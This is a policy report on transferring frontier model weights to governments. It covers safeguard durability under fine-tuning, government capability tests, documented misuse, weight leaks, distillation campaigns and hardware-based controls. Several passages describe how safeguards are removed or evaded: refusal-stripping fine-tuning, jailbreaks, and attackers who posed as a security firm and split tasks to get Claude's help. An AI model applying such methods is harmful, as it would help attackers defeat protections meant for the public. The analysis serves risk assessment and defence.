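Researchers have tried to make safeguards more durable, and they usually measure success by the number of fine-tuning steps a safeguard withstands. In each step, the training software processes a batch of text and adjusts the weights slightly. According to *TamperBench* (2026), a standard set of tests for comparing such defences, researchers who introduce a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of steps. When other researchers attack the same defences, the best last several hundred. Some of this difference probably arises because each team chooses its own attacks and measure of success.

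### Filtering the training data

Training a model to refuse a question usually leaves the answer in its weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to keep models from learning dangerous facts at all. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They left the text unfiltered for one model and filtered out material related to biological threats for the others.

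The filter first checked documents against a list of technical terms. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, over 90% of the total, went into the training data. The stricter version of the filter discarded the rest. In the milder version, a small classifier screened the suspicious documents in the last phase of training and restored the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

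To see whether the filtering had worked, the team used a public multiple-choice test about biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the team removed the questions that models could answer without reading them. It also ran a harder version in which the model does not see the alternatives side by side, and there the filtered models did no better than chance. In other subjects they did as well as the unfiltered model.

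The team then attacked its own models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text that the filter had removed. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training. When the researchers instead fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopaedia articles, safeguards added after training quickly stopped working, but the filtered models still lacked the knowledge that had been filtered out. A finance ministry that fine-tuned a model on tax files might therefore remove safeguards of the first kind without meaning to, but would be much less likely to restore what a good filter had kept out.

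This is probably the best result so far for a supplier that wants to transfer a model safely, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues accept that this is not much and that anyone able to run the first hundred steps could run thousands more. They expect the training text to be the greater obstacle. The biology test is part of a collection of tests and datasets that cost more than $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker's own collection might cost tens of thousands. Truly dangerous material would also require experts, whom most criminals don't have. A government can afford such sums and employs biologists. The filter therefore protects well against an individual who obtains the weights, but much less well against a state that receives them and wants a weapon.

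Filtering also leaves other gaps:

- The models could still use dangerous information that a user gave them or that they found through a search tool. (Somebody who can find the material could also read it without the model, so the extra danger may be small.) A second kind of safeguard closed this gap, but none of the combinations that the team tried withstood fine-tuning and supplied information together.
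- Filtering seems to work for facts but not for habits. Models that had seen little abusive text in training were no more reliably resistant to producing it.
- The models were small, and weak even for their size, so the result may not carry over to something like K3.

Casper and colleagues add that nobody knows how well filtering training data would work against cyberattacks, where harmful and useful knowledge overlap heavily. A model that had never read about malicious software would be little use to hackers, but also to defenders like Hugging Face's security team in July.

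### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to measure how dangerous other people could make it. Developers of open models had usually tested how often the released version refused harmful requests, which reveals little about an altered version. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acted as an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, and then to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

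The altered model refused almost nothing and lost none of its general ability. The attempt to add dangerous skills was less successful. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered model beat o3, the company's closed model from earlier that year, by one point on one test and did worse on the other three. On four tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, it did about as well as o3 on average. In hacking, its slight improvement on professional-level puzzles could have been chance. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each puzzle to solve three quarters of them, which would be hard to do unnoticed on a real network. Neither it nor o3 could finish an attack on a simulated network without hints.

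OpenAI's policy rates a model "High" in biology if it would give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that its safety advisory group judged the altered model to be below "High" in both biology and hacking. OpenAI then released the original model.

The study tested a much weaker form of filtering than O'Brien and colleagues did, so its results need not contradict theirs. OpenAI had used about half as much of several biology datasets for gpt-oss as for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability, yet after both had learned not to refuse, they did about equally well in biology. O'Brien and colleagues removed everything suspicious, whereas a model can probably learn most of the same facts from half a dataset. Casper and colleagues also suspect that the details of filtering matter, and complain that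 developers seldom publish how much they filtered.

OpenAI's method is much better than testing only the released version, and its result was reassuring in August 2025, but only about the model's abilities, because the safeguards had failed. If a more capable model lost its refusals just as easily, a similar study might show that no safe release was possible. The result may also become outdated. OpenAI used the best training methods it had at the time, but somebody with the same weights can use better methods next year, and OpenAI cannot take the weights back if those methods work. Özcan and colleagues object that the company set its own standard and judged its own release without outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published similarly capable models with no comparable tests. As of August 2026, a revised version of *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*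 identified no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release.

The UK institute considers filtered training data and audits with full model access two of the most important defences. Its staff helped write *Deep Ignorance*, so its endorsement of filtering is not independent evidence. But both defences have an advantage over the alternatives because the supplier applies them before the transfer. A supplier that gives weights privately to a state could also let that state's experts take part in the audit, which would help the recipient look for hidden faults like those described earlier.

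### Government tests in 2026

The best public evidence on Chinese models comes from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to trick a model into answering. But it never refused in ten agent tasks that required a working attack on browser software and stated no malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI tested the model with its built-in refusals in place and treats the results as a minimum, because people who run their own copies can remove those refusals.

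Other Chinese models have done worse. In CAISI's tests, one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, according to an article in Just Security. A user who wanted such help would not have needed to remove any safeguards.

Kimi K3 is a useful case because governments tested it between its launch as a service on 16 July and the release of its weights on 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, reports that K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting any of the offensive work in the tests. One test was to take over a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and its designers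 had deliberately left a way through. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly protected systems by itself once somebody had given it a way in.

Those four days were Moonshot's last chance to impose stronger safeguards on every user of K3. It published the weights on schedule. The test networks differ too much for an exact comparison with OpenAI's study, but it is clear enough that open-weight models have become better at simulated attacks. In August 2025 an altered gpt-oss could not finish one without hints, and less than a year later an unaltered open-weight model sometimes could.

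### Documented misuse

The best-established harm comes from image models. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The evidence concerns the type of tool rather than particular offenders. A hosted service can block such requests and report the people who make them, but the developer of a downloaded model never learns of the requests.

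The evidence on hacking is much less certain. It is often clear that attackers used an open-weight model, but not that they used its weights:

- CrowdStrike had direct access to the four groups' servers, so its finding that they used DeepSeek's models is firm. But the published account leaves open whether they downloaded the weights or used a hosted copy, and most of the models they used were versions of Claude.
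- Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports a finding by TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, that Chinese state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI. TeamT5 could not always identify the model, and the groups may have had other reasons to attack more often.
- A lone Chinese-speaking hacker reportedly ran automated attacks with DeepSeek after Western services had refused to help. If so, this would be the clearest case of safeguards on one model sending an attacker to another. But the source, the OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), is a database entry with a summary written by AI.
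- In 2025 a malicious program called LAMEHUG sent requests to Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5 to help it collect documents. VPNCentral's *Threat Actors Use AI Tools for 30-Minute Domain Compromise in 2025*, a secondhand summary of CrowdStrike's work, also lists Fancy Bear, a group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence, as a user of Qwen2.5. But LAMEHUG reached the model through Hugging Face, which could have blocked it.

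None of these accounts shows that hackers ran a downloaded copy on their own machines. Some surely have, since doing so leaves the fewest traces for investigators, so the lack of proven cases is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare. The record on catastrophes is more reassuring because they would be hard to miss. Özcan and colleagues had seen no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models by July 2025, but they warned against treating this as proof of safety while the models were improving so quickly.

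### Hosted safeguards also fail

Hosted models have a longer record of misuse in hacking. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes logs that hackers accidentally exposed and Cisco's security researchers studied. The hackers relied mostly on closed models and easily got past their safeguards. ThreatDown (2026) found that criminals who advertise their own AI usually resell access to a mainstream model, and that models built from scratch for crime are extremely rare. The OpenAI models behind the July attack on Hugging Face were also closed, and one of them had not yet been released (Fortune, 2026).

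Hosting a model does not always prevent misuse, but it can help the supplier investigate misuse afterward. In one hacking campaign, the attackers told Claude that it worked for a security firm and split the job into small, innocent-looking tasks. Futurism's *You're a Red Teamer, Claude* quotes Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Anthropic could make this estimate because it had a record of the requests, which only the attackers would have had if they had used a downloaded model.

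Criminals' preference for hosted models may also be temporary. They presumably choose hosted models because these are better, cheaper to start using and still easy to trick. If suppliers got better at closing accounts and detecting users' false stories, some criminals would move to open models, as the lone hacker reportedly did. Better hosted safeguards would then protect people mainly from attackers for whom an open model was not good enough.

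### Harm compared with what was already available

A transfer does less damage if attackers could have done the same thing without it. The additional danger is called marginal risk, and NTIA counts only this part, measuring it against closed models and other existing technology. On this basis it concluded in July 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but that restrictions might become necessary later. OpenAI used the same reasoning for gpt-oss. On most biology tests, another open-weight model already did as well or nearly as well, so keeping gpt-oss closed would have denied attackers very little. (OpenAI had not fine-tuned the rival models for danger, so the true difference was probably even smaller.)

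This is a sound way to judge a single release, but it can fail over a series of releases. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 100 on some test, and the best open model scores 70. If each new release adds 3 points, every developer can truthfully say that its model adds little to what is already available, and the tenth release reaches 100. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend that developers also assess absolute risk.

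How much risk an open release adds also depends on what attackers can already get from hosted models. OpenAI compared gpt-oss in biology with a version of o3 that did not refuse, assuming that a clever attacker could get about as much from the real o3. If hosted safeguards were much better, attackers would get less from o3, and releasing an equally capable open model would add more to their abilities. The claim that hosted safeguards fail therefore supports the claim that an open release adds little risk, and better safeguards would weaken both.

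Keeping a model closed mostly gives defenders time to prepare. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from the previous December, and about as capable at hacking as a Claude model from February. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. So once a hosted model gains a dangerous ability, the public may have between four and eight months before anyone can download something similar. During that time, software companies can use the hosted model to find and fix weaknesses. Defences against biological attack take longer to build, but some don't depend on controlling models. Özcan and colleagues suggest stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would work equally well whether an attacker used a hosted model, a downloaded one or a textbook.

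Defenders also gain from open weights. CAISI treated GLM-5.2's willingness to develop attacks as a weakness, but a similar tolerance probably explains why it could analyse Hugging Face's logs when Claude would not. Casper and colleagues also cite the independent safety research that became possible when DeepSeek published R1. These gains are easier to show for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same skills, than for biology. A public release brings larger gains than a private transfer, because it reaches every defender instead of one.

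For a joint project considering whether to give its newest model to an outside state, the marginal-risk argument is much weaker than it was for gpt-oss. A frontier model is by definition ahead of any model people can already download, so the transfer would give a dangerous recipient several months' advantage. If the project waited until open models caught up, the transfer would add little danger but would also be worth less to the recipient. The danger of an early transfer depends mostly on who ends up with the model, so even if the ministry that receives it is careful and may never misuse it, the supplier has to consider everyone who might get a copy from that ministry.

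## Onward spread to third parties

A model that a supplier gives to one ministry can reach other people by four routes:

| Route | What happens | Can it happen while only the supplier has the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate re-transfer | The ministry gives the file to an ally or a company | No |
| Leak or theft | An employee publishes the file, or an intruder copies it | Yes, but only from the supplier |
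| Derived models | Somebody fine-tunes or compresses the model and passes on the result | No |
| Distillation | Somebody trains a new model on the model's answers | Yes |

According to premise 4, a supplier that hands over the weights loses its power to limit the model's spread to third parties. That power was already incomplete, because thieves can steal the supplier's own copy and anyone who can buy the model's answers can train another model on them. The loss is greatest for re-transfer and derived models, which a supplier can prevent completely while nobody else has the weights.

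### How two private transfers became public

In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of LLaMA, its first Llama model, to researchers it approved case by case. About a week later, somebody posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. CyberScoop reported that the model was soon easy to find as a torrent. People sharing a torrent send pieces of the file to one another, so there is no central server to shut down. Somebody also proposed adding a torrent link to Meta's own GitHub page for the model.

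The French company Mistral lost control of a model in a similar way the following January. A user called Miqu Dev uploaded a model, miqu-1-70b, to Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. People suspected it came from Mistral because it used Mistral's prompt format. VentureBeat reported that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. The file was a compressed, watermarked copy of an older model that Mistral had built on Meta's Llama 2. Someone soon published a version converted back to an uncompressed format.

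In early user tests summarised by The Decoder, the leaked model matched or outperformed Mixtral, the strongest model Mistral had chosen to publish. Mensch apparently did not ask for the leaked model to be removed. He commented on the Hugging Face page that the uploader "might consider attribution", and the file was still there when VentureBeat reported the story.

One of the customer's employees, not the customer itself, decided to publish Mistral's model. A supplier that trusts a government therefore also has to trust everyone in that government who can copy the file, and the contractors who maintain its computers. But the two leaks are poor evidence of how often a well-guarded copy would leak. Meta sent LLaMA to researchers around the world, and Mensch said that Mistral had distributed its old model "quite openly", whereas a ministry could keep its copy on a few machines with no internet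 connection. Private transfers that don't leak also attract no attention, so nobody can count them and calculate a failure rate.

In a more recent case, reported in November by the Taiwanese news site Yam News (2026), intruders reached some customers' datasets and incomplete model weights at Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for others. On 6 October Fireworks found somebody misusing its internal credentials, but at first it detected no access to customers' models or datasets. On 24 October intruders used a security failure at one of its cloud providers to get into its development machines. Incomplete weights are probably of little use, and the attack seems to have been part of a trade in stolen access to models. Still, a customer that had protected its own computers perfectly could have been exposed through Fireworks' cloud provider, and a ministry that runs its model on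 rented machines takes the same risk.

Outsiders can also gain access to a hosted model without getting the weights. In April 2026 a group began using Anthropic's Mythos on the day the company announced a limited release. The group got in through an outside vendor's systems after guessing the model's online location from information in an earlier data breach, according to TechYes' *Anthropic mythos unauthorized users access security* (2026). Anthropic could end this kind of access by closing the way in, which would not work after a theft of weights.

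### How the risk grows with the number of holders

Suppose that each holder of the weights has a 2% chance of losing them in any year, independently of the others. The 2% is only an illustration, since nobody has the data to estimate the real figure. One holder then has a 98% chance of getting through a year without a loss. To find the chance that at least one of several holders loses the weights, multiply the 98% by itself once for each holder in each year, and subtract the result from 1:

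chance of at least one loss = 1 − 0.98^(holders × years)

For one holder over three years, this is 1 − 0.98³, or about 6%. For ten holders over three years, it is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%.

| Holders | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 6% | 10% |
| 2 | 4% | 11% | 18% |
| 10 | 18% | 45% | 64% |

The supplier is also a holder, so some risk exists before the first transfer. If the supplier has the same 2% annual risk as every other holder, that transfer raises the three-year risk from 6% to 11%. Even companies that take security seriously make mistakes. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, through a release packaging error (Fortune, 2026). The mistake did not expose any weights.

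One careless holder can add more risk than several careful ones. If nine holders each have a 1% annual risk of losing the weights and a tenth has a 20% risk, the chance of at least one loss over three years is 61%. Without the tenth holder, it is 24%. The supplier would reduce the risk more by refusing that recipient than by halving the risk at all the others. These figures assume that the holders' risks are independent, which they may not be. If all ten bought the same security software, one flaw could expose them all. The chance of any loss would then be lower than calculated, but a loss would be more likely to involve several holders.

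The three-year figure may also overstate the danger for a frontier model. If open models keep catching up with the frontier within four to eight months, a leak in the third year will give most people little they cannot already download. If ten holders each have a 2% annual risk of a leak, the chance of at least one leak in the first eight months is only about 13%. A supplier considering a transfer can rely on this much lower figure only if other companies keep publishing strong models.

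### Promises not to pass the weights on

Governments that sell weapons face a similar problem. They usually make the buyer promise to use the weapons only for agreed purposes and not to pass them on without permission. These promises can hold even under heavy pressure. In 2022 Germany wanted to send Ukraine Swiss-made ammunition for anti-aircraft tanks, but it had promised Switzerland not to re-export it. Switzerland twice refused permission because of its neutrality, and Germany did not send the ammunition.

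Germany would no longer have had the ammunition if it had sent it on, but a ministry that gives away a copy of its model still has the original, so an inspector would find nothing missing. The promise not to re-transfer the model therefore works mainly when a re-transfer would become public. If a neighbouring government openly ran its tax office on the model, hundreds of officials would use it, and somebody would probably recognise it, as users recognised Mistral's prompt format. If the ministry quietly gave a copy to a friendly intelligence service, the supplier might never know.

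A supplier can make leaks easier to trace by watermarking the model, making small changes to the weights that differ for each recipient. It can then match a leaked copy to the recipient that lost it. Mensch did not say whether Mistral's watermark had led the company to its customer. A watermark helps only if the supplier can examine the leaked copy, and further training may damage the watermark. But a ministry that knows its copy is marked has a good reason to control who can access the file.

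Export rules can cover people who have made no promise. American law restricts re-export, the sending of a controlled American item from one foreign country to another, and Washington can cut off foreign companies that break the rules from American suppliers. The January 2025 rule on closed models, since withdrawn, would have worked this way. A company with American customers would take such a rule seriously, but an anonymous person on 4chan would not, and a government that had already decided to defy Washington might not either. The law is also less clear when the file comes from outside the United States. Ferrari considers it "unsettled at best" how export controls apply to a Chinese model file already on a server in Frankfurt or Dallas.

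For a private transfer, promises about security may be worth more than the promise not to share. The recipient could agree to keep the weights on named machines, limit who can copy them, and report any loss within a day, so that the supplier could warn hospitals and software companies before attackers had learned to use the model. (It might also tie the weights to particular chips, though that could restore some of its power over the recipient.)

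When a model is released publicly, recipients usually don't have to promise not to share it. Chinese developers have also moved towards licences that allow redistribution. Meinhardt and colleagues note that DeepSeek restricted redistribution of V3 in December 2024 but published R1 the next month under the MIT licence, which permits it.

### Models built on other models

Most of the measurable spread of open models happens through derived models. Developers who upload one to Hugging Face can name the model it came from, which lets the site count each family's derived models. Constellation Research quotes the site's August 2026 report, which counted 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen and 82,506 from Google's models. Qwen's total was 2.6 times the total for all of Meta's models (roughly 58,000) and 4.7 times the total for the Llama family alone (roughly 32,000). Developers added between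 180 and 210 Qwen-based models a day during the first seven months of the year.

Alibaba gives a much higher total for Qwen, more than 300,000, according to Fortune (2026). Some of the difference may come from models on other websites. Hugging Face's figures are also hard to reconcile. Its *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* counted more than 113,000 Qwen-based models in mid-2025, but if developers had added about 200 a day since January 2026, the total at the start of that year would have been only around 109,000. Either the number fell in the second half of 2025 or, more likely, the counting method changed.

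In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) measured each model family's share of new derived models. Qwen's share rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Llama's peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%. They counted only language models with more than five downloads and excluded copies that people had merely repackaged to run on personal computers. Their method depends on uploaders naming the original model, and it misses derived models that companies or governments keep private.

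These numbers show that people are building on open models rapidly, but they probably overstate how widely a frontier model would spread. In Lambert and Brand's data, models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about three quarters of downloads. A student can fine-tune a model of that size on one good graphics card. Far fewer people can run or fine-tune a model as large as Kimi K3, although a government that can do so could also make smaller models from it and pass those on.

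Derived models also make a promise about re-transfer harder to write. If the agreement covers only "the weights", the ministry could fine-tune the model for a few hours and argue that the result is a different file. If it covers everything made with the model's help, it may forbid the ministry from sharing even a small program that sorts tax letters. After several rounds of derivation, it may be impossible to tell whose terms apply. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train smaller models built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3, so the Llama-based ones have one Chinese and one American ancestor. Ferrari writes that no one tracks this descent. He suggests that companies offering models for download should disclose what each was distilled from and who altered it. This would help honest buyers, but someone trying to hide a model's origin could leave the information out.

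### Distillation from a hosted model

DeepSeek distilled its own model, which is ordinary practice, but developers can also distill a competitor's model without having its weights. They send the model a very large number of questions, record its answers, and train their own model to produce similar ones. Their model learns some of the original's abilities, so hosting a model instead of releasing its weights cannot completely stop this kind of spread.

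Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude, which Anthropic does not sell in China. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with over 13 million by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot and over 150,000 by DeepSeek. The average of about 670 exchanges per account would not stand out much for a single busy customer. The companies bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic banned. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

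In September 2026 three American security agencies made a broader accusation in an advisory that named the same three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. It described distillation as "the core" of how the six develop AI. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the advisory alleged Moonshot had used 18 American models, including Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and K3. The agencies accepted that distillation also has legitimate uses. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* adds that they thought the campaigns had run "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying Beijing had ordered them. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, and a Chinese embassy spokesman called the accusations an attack on China's AI development.

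The accusers have a stake in this, since Anthropic competes with these companies and the US government wants to slow them down. But Anthropic traced the traffic through IP addresses and request details, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This is fairly strong evidence that the companies collected Claude's answers, but much weaker evidence of how good their models would have been without them. For example, because of the June suspension, Fable 5 had been publicly available for only about 18 days before Moonshot launched K3, so it could hardly have been the source of most of K3's abilities.

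A host can still make distillation slower and more expensive by banning accounts, limiting how much each one uses, and hiding the model's reasoning from customers. Developers with the weights could query the model as much as their chips allowed without anyone noticing. They could also record the probability the model gave to every possible next token, which teaches a new model more than the finished text does. Transferring a model makes distillation easier, but refusing to transfer it doesn't guarantee that its abilities will stay private.

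The protection that hosting gives may change. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, argued in April that distilled models might not keep up as companies got better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). This seems plausible for later models, because a company that trains on another model's answers needs new ones whenever that model improves, though better detection would not undo what a distilled model has already learned.

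The defences can also harm ordinary customers. The September advisory recommended that suppliers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web points out that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. A finance ministry that sends 100,000 similar requests a month might look suspicious. Stronger defences of this kind give the ministry more reason to want its own copy of the model.

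### What third parties gain

Spread can benefit the states that receive the model. In the earlier example, a ministry's own copy cut the supplier's leverage over it from 40 to 20. Suppose Brazil's finance ministry receives a copy and passes it to its counterpart in Uruguay, which is in the same position. The supplier's leverage over Uruguay then falls by the same amount, although the supplier never agreed to give Uruguay anything. A supplier that wants to keep its leverage over ten states therefore has to consider all ten before it transfers a model to one.

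Meinhardt and colleagues expect something similar from Chinese open models, which may reduce other countries' reliance on American companies that sell access through APIs. Singapore's national AI programme has decided to build its main language model on Qwen3. But Meinhardt and colleagues warn that a state may still depend on a foreign company for the computers that run the model. Huawei, for example, sells DeepSeek's models through its cloud services in South Africa.

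The supplier's government may even want the supplier's models to spread. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, a chapter of its 2024 report, argues that American open models could strengthen alliances, and that allies could promote them to other countries, which might then use Chinese models less. The same chapter warns that hostile states could use the models for military research. NTIA could not say how much the models would help those states compared with doing their own research.

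Brazil could also help Uruguay without giving it the weights, by running the model for both countries. This would leave one copy to guard instead of two. Uruguay could turn to Brazil if Washington cut off the original service, but Brazil could meter Uruguay's use and threaten to stop it. A joint project that let recipients serve their neighbours but not pass on the weights would limit the number of copies while giving the neighbours more choice of supplier. The value of that choice to Uruguay would depend on whether the project, or a government behind it, could order Brazil to stop serving it.

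## Whether recall can be kept without the power to coerce

Under Premise 4, whoever can stop a hacker from using a copy of the model can also stop the finance ministry from using it. If these two powers could be separated, a supplier could deliver a model and keep a way to stop serious misuse without being able to threaten the ministry over trade. Six designs might achieve some of this, and a supplier could combine several of them. Most would give the ministry something between service access and a full transfer. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* doesn't count models locked to particular hardware as open-weight releases, because the user cannot run them independently.

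### A sealed model on the ministry's premises

A sealed model runs on a machine in the ministry's own building, but the ministry can only send it requests and read the answers, not copy the weights or remove the safeguards. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) describes an early design, MLCapsule (2021), that ran the model in an isolated part of the user's own device, keeping the inputs on the device and the supplier's weights hidden.

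Google now sells its Gemini models in a similar form. Sambi's *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (2026) describes one version that runs fully disconnected on hardware from Google, and another that stays connected and runs on the customer's own hardware. SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* lists GovTech Singapore and two other Singaporean agencies among the early users. In April 2026 the American cloud company Cirrascale announced a smaller option, a single Dell server with eight Nvidia chips. VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) reports the seller's claims about this new product. Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, says that the weights exist only in memory that empties when the power goes off. If anyone tampers with the server, it reportedly shuts down, records the violation and has to go back to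 Cirrascale, Dell or Google.

Nobody can remotely stop a machine that has no connection. But if a power cut erases the model, somebody has to load it again, and a ministry should find out who can do that before it signs. If only the supplier can, the supplier could end the ministry's use of the model after a power cut by refusing to reload it. Cirrascale also offers billing by the token, so some use of a sealed machine can again be metered, even though the ministry's files stay private.

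A supplier could also give up the off switch completely. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes AI chips with a second processor that enforces rules on the first, inside a case that erases its secret keys if someone opens it. One use would be to give another state "irrevocable private black box access" to a leading developer's model. That state could not alter the model, pass it on or remove its safeguards.

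Premise 4 is therefore too broad. A supplier that delivered such a machine could not recall the model but would keep the existing safeguards in place and limit further spread. The power to add safeguards later is harder to separate from the power to coerce. If updates are optional, the ministry can decline them, as *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out. If the machine stops working without them, the supplier can disable it by withholding the next update.

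Under this arrangement, the ministry loses the ability to inspect or retrain the model and has to accept its refusals. A sealed model with the same filters as Claude would presumably have rejected Hugging Face's attack logs too. OpenMined suggests that users could attach verifiable proof of who they are and where their data came from so that a supplier could allow narrow exceptions, though the supplier would still decide whether to allow them.

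### Chips that can prove what they are running

To seal a model, the supplier encrypts the weights and releases the key only to approved machines:

1. The chip records which software it has loaded and signs the record with a secret key that its manufacturer built in.
2. The supplier checks that the chip is genuine and that the software is the approved version, with the safeguards included. This check is called remote attestation.
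3. The supplier sends the key to the weights in a form that only that chip can read.

Anyone who copies the file gets only the encrypted version. This prevents ordinary theft, re-transfer and the removal of safeguards, but it does not stop harmful requests that the safeguards miss.

Cloud companies already sell the underlying technology, known as confidential computing, mainly to protect customers from whoever operates the computers. It slows models only slightly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a slowdown of under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and almost none for one with 70 billion. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the encryption also covers the chips' memory and the links between them, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). A sealed version of Kimi K3 would need this protection across a large cluster. Twenty H100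 chips can hold its weights, but *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that Moonshot recommends running it on 64 or more chips.

Who can switch the model off depends on how long the chip keeps the key. Nobody can if the chip keeps it permanently, but if the chip has to fetch it again after each restart, whoever runs the key server can refuse to send it. The chip's manufacturer also gains some power, because the supplier relies on it to confirm that a chip is genuine. If the US government ordered Nvidia to stop confirming chips in one country, even a European supplier might be unable to send keys there.

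The design also assumes that a chip's owner cannot extract the secrets stored on it, even if that owner is a government with good laboratories and several years to try. *CloakLM* (2026) warns that someone with physical access to the hardware may still be able to recover the weights. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, add that an attacker may need to break only one device to extract a model, and would then have an ordinary copy. A seal therefore protects well against a careless employee or a criminal gang, but is much less reliable against a determined state.

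*Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford and Saravanan, 2024) describes a weaker alternative, which is to alter models so that they work properly only on particular hardware. This makes a stolen copy inconvenient to use, but a thief willing to adapt the model can still get some value from it. Homomorphic encryption is a stronger alternative. The ministry would run a model that stays encrypted throughout, and only the supplier could prepare the inputs, so the supplier could stop the ministry at any time by refusing to prepare them. But existing systems can handle only models with tens of millions of weights, and K3 is at least 28,000 times larger.

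### Licences that expire

A stop command is a poor way for a supplier to switch off a delivered model, because the machine's owner can block it. Petrie and colleagues conclude that the only reliable method is a licence that expires unless somebody renews it, so that the machine stops if no message arrives.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposes a licence in the form of a signed message that allows a chip to do a certain amount of work. The chip counts its work and halts when it has used up the allowance. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes a milder version, in which the chip only slows down. A courier could deliver the licence on a memory stick, so the machine needs no internet connection. Expiring licences are common in ordinary software, but the versions for AI chips are proposals,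 and they assume that the owner cannot tamper with the counter or the clock.

A licence of this kind would also restore metering. If the supplier issued a monthly licence for 1.68 billion tokens instead of the 2.1 billion that the finance ministry uses, the ministry could process only 80,000 of its 100,000 tax files.

The supplier's leverage also depends on what the licence covers. If it covers one model, the ministry can run a different one on the same chips after the licence expires. If it covers the chips, as in the 2024 design, refusing to renew it also disables any rival model the ministry installed as a fallback. That would give the supplier, or its government, more leverage than it had when it only sold a service.

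The length of the licence determines how quickly a supplier can stop misuse and how quickly it can hurt the ministry. In the earlier example, a ministry without its own copy would lose 80 if cut off without warning, but only 25 after a year spent preparing alternatives. With a one-week licence, the supplier can stop an attacker within a week, but it can also threaten the ministry with a loss of nearly 80. If the supplier instead issues a new twelve-month licence every month, the ministry always has at least eleven months' notice. The threatened loss then falls to about 25, close to the 20 that remains after an irrevocable transfer. But the supplier would need at least eleven months to stop an attacker, and by then anyone could probably download a similar model. A notice period of about three months might be a tolerable compromise, though it would be too slow to stop a cyberattack already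 under way.

### A key split among five parties

The supplier does not have to control the licence alone. Suppose the supplier's government, the ministry's government and three other states each hold a signing key, and the machine accepts a renewal signed by any three of the five.

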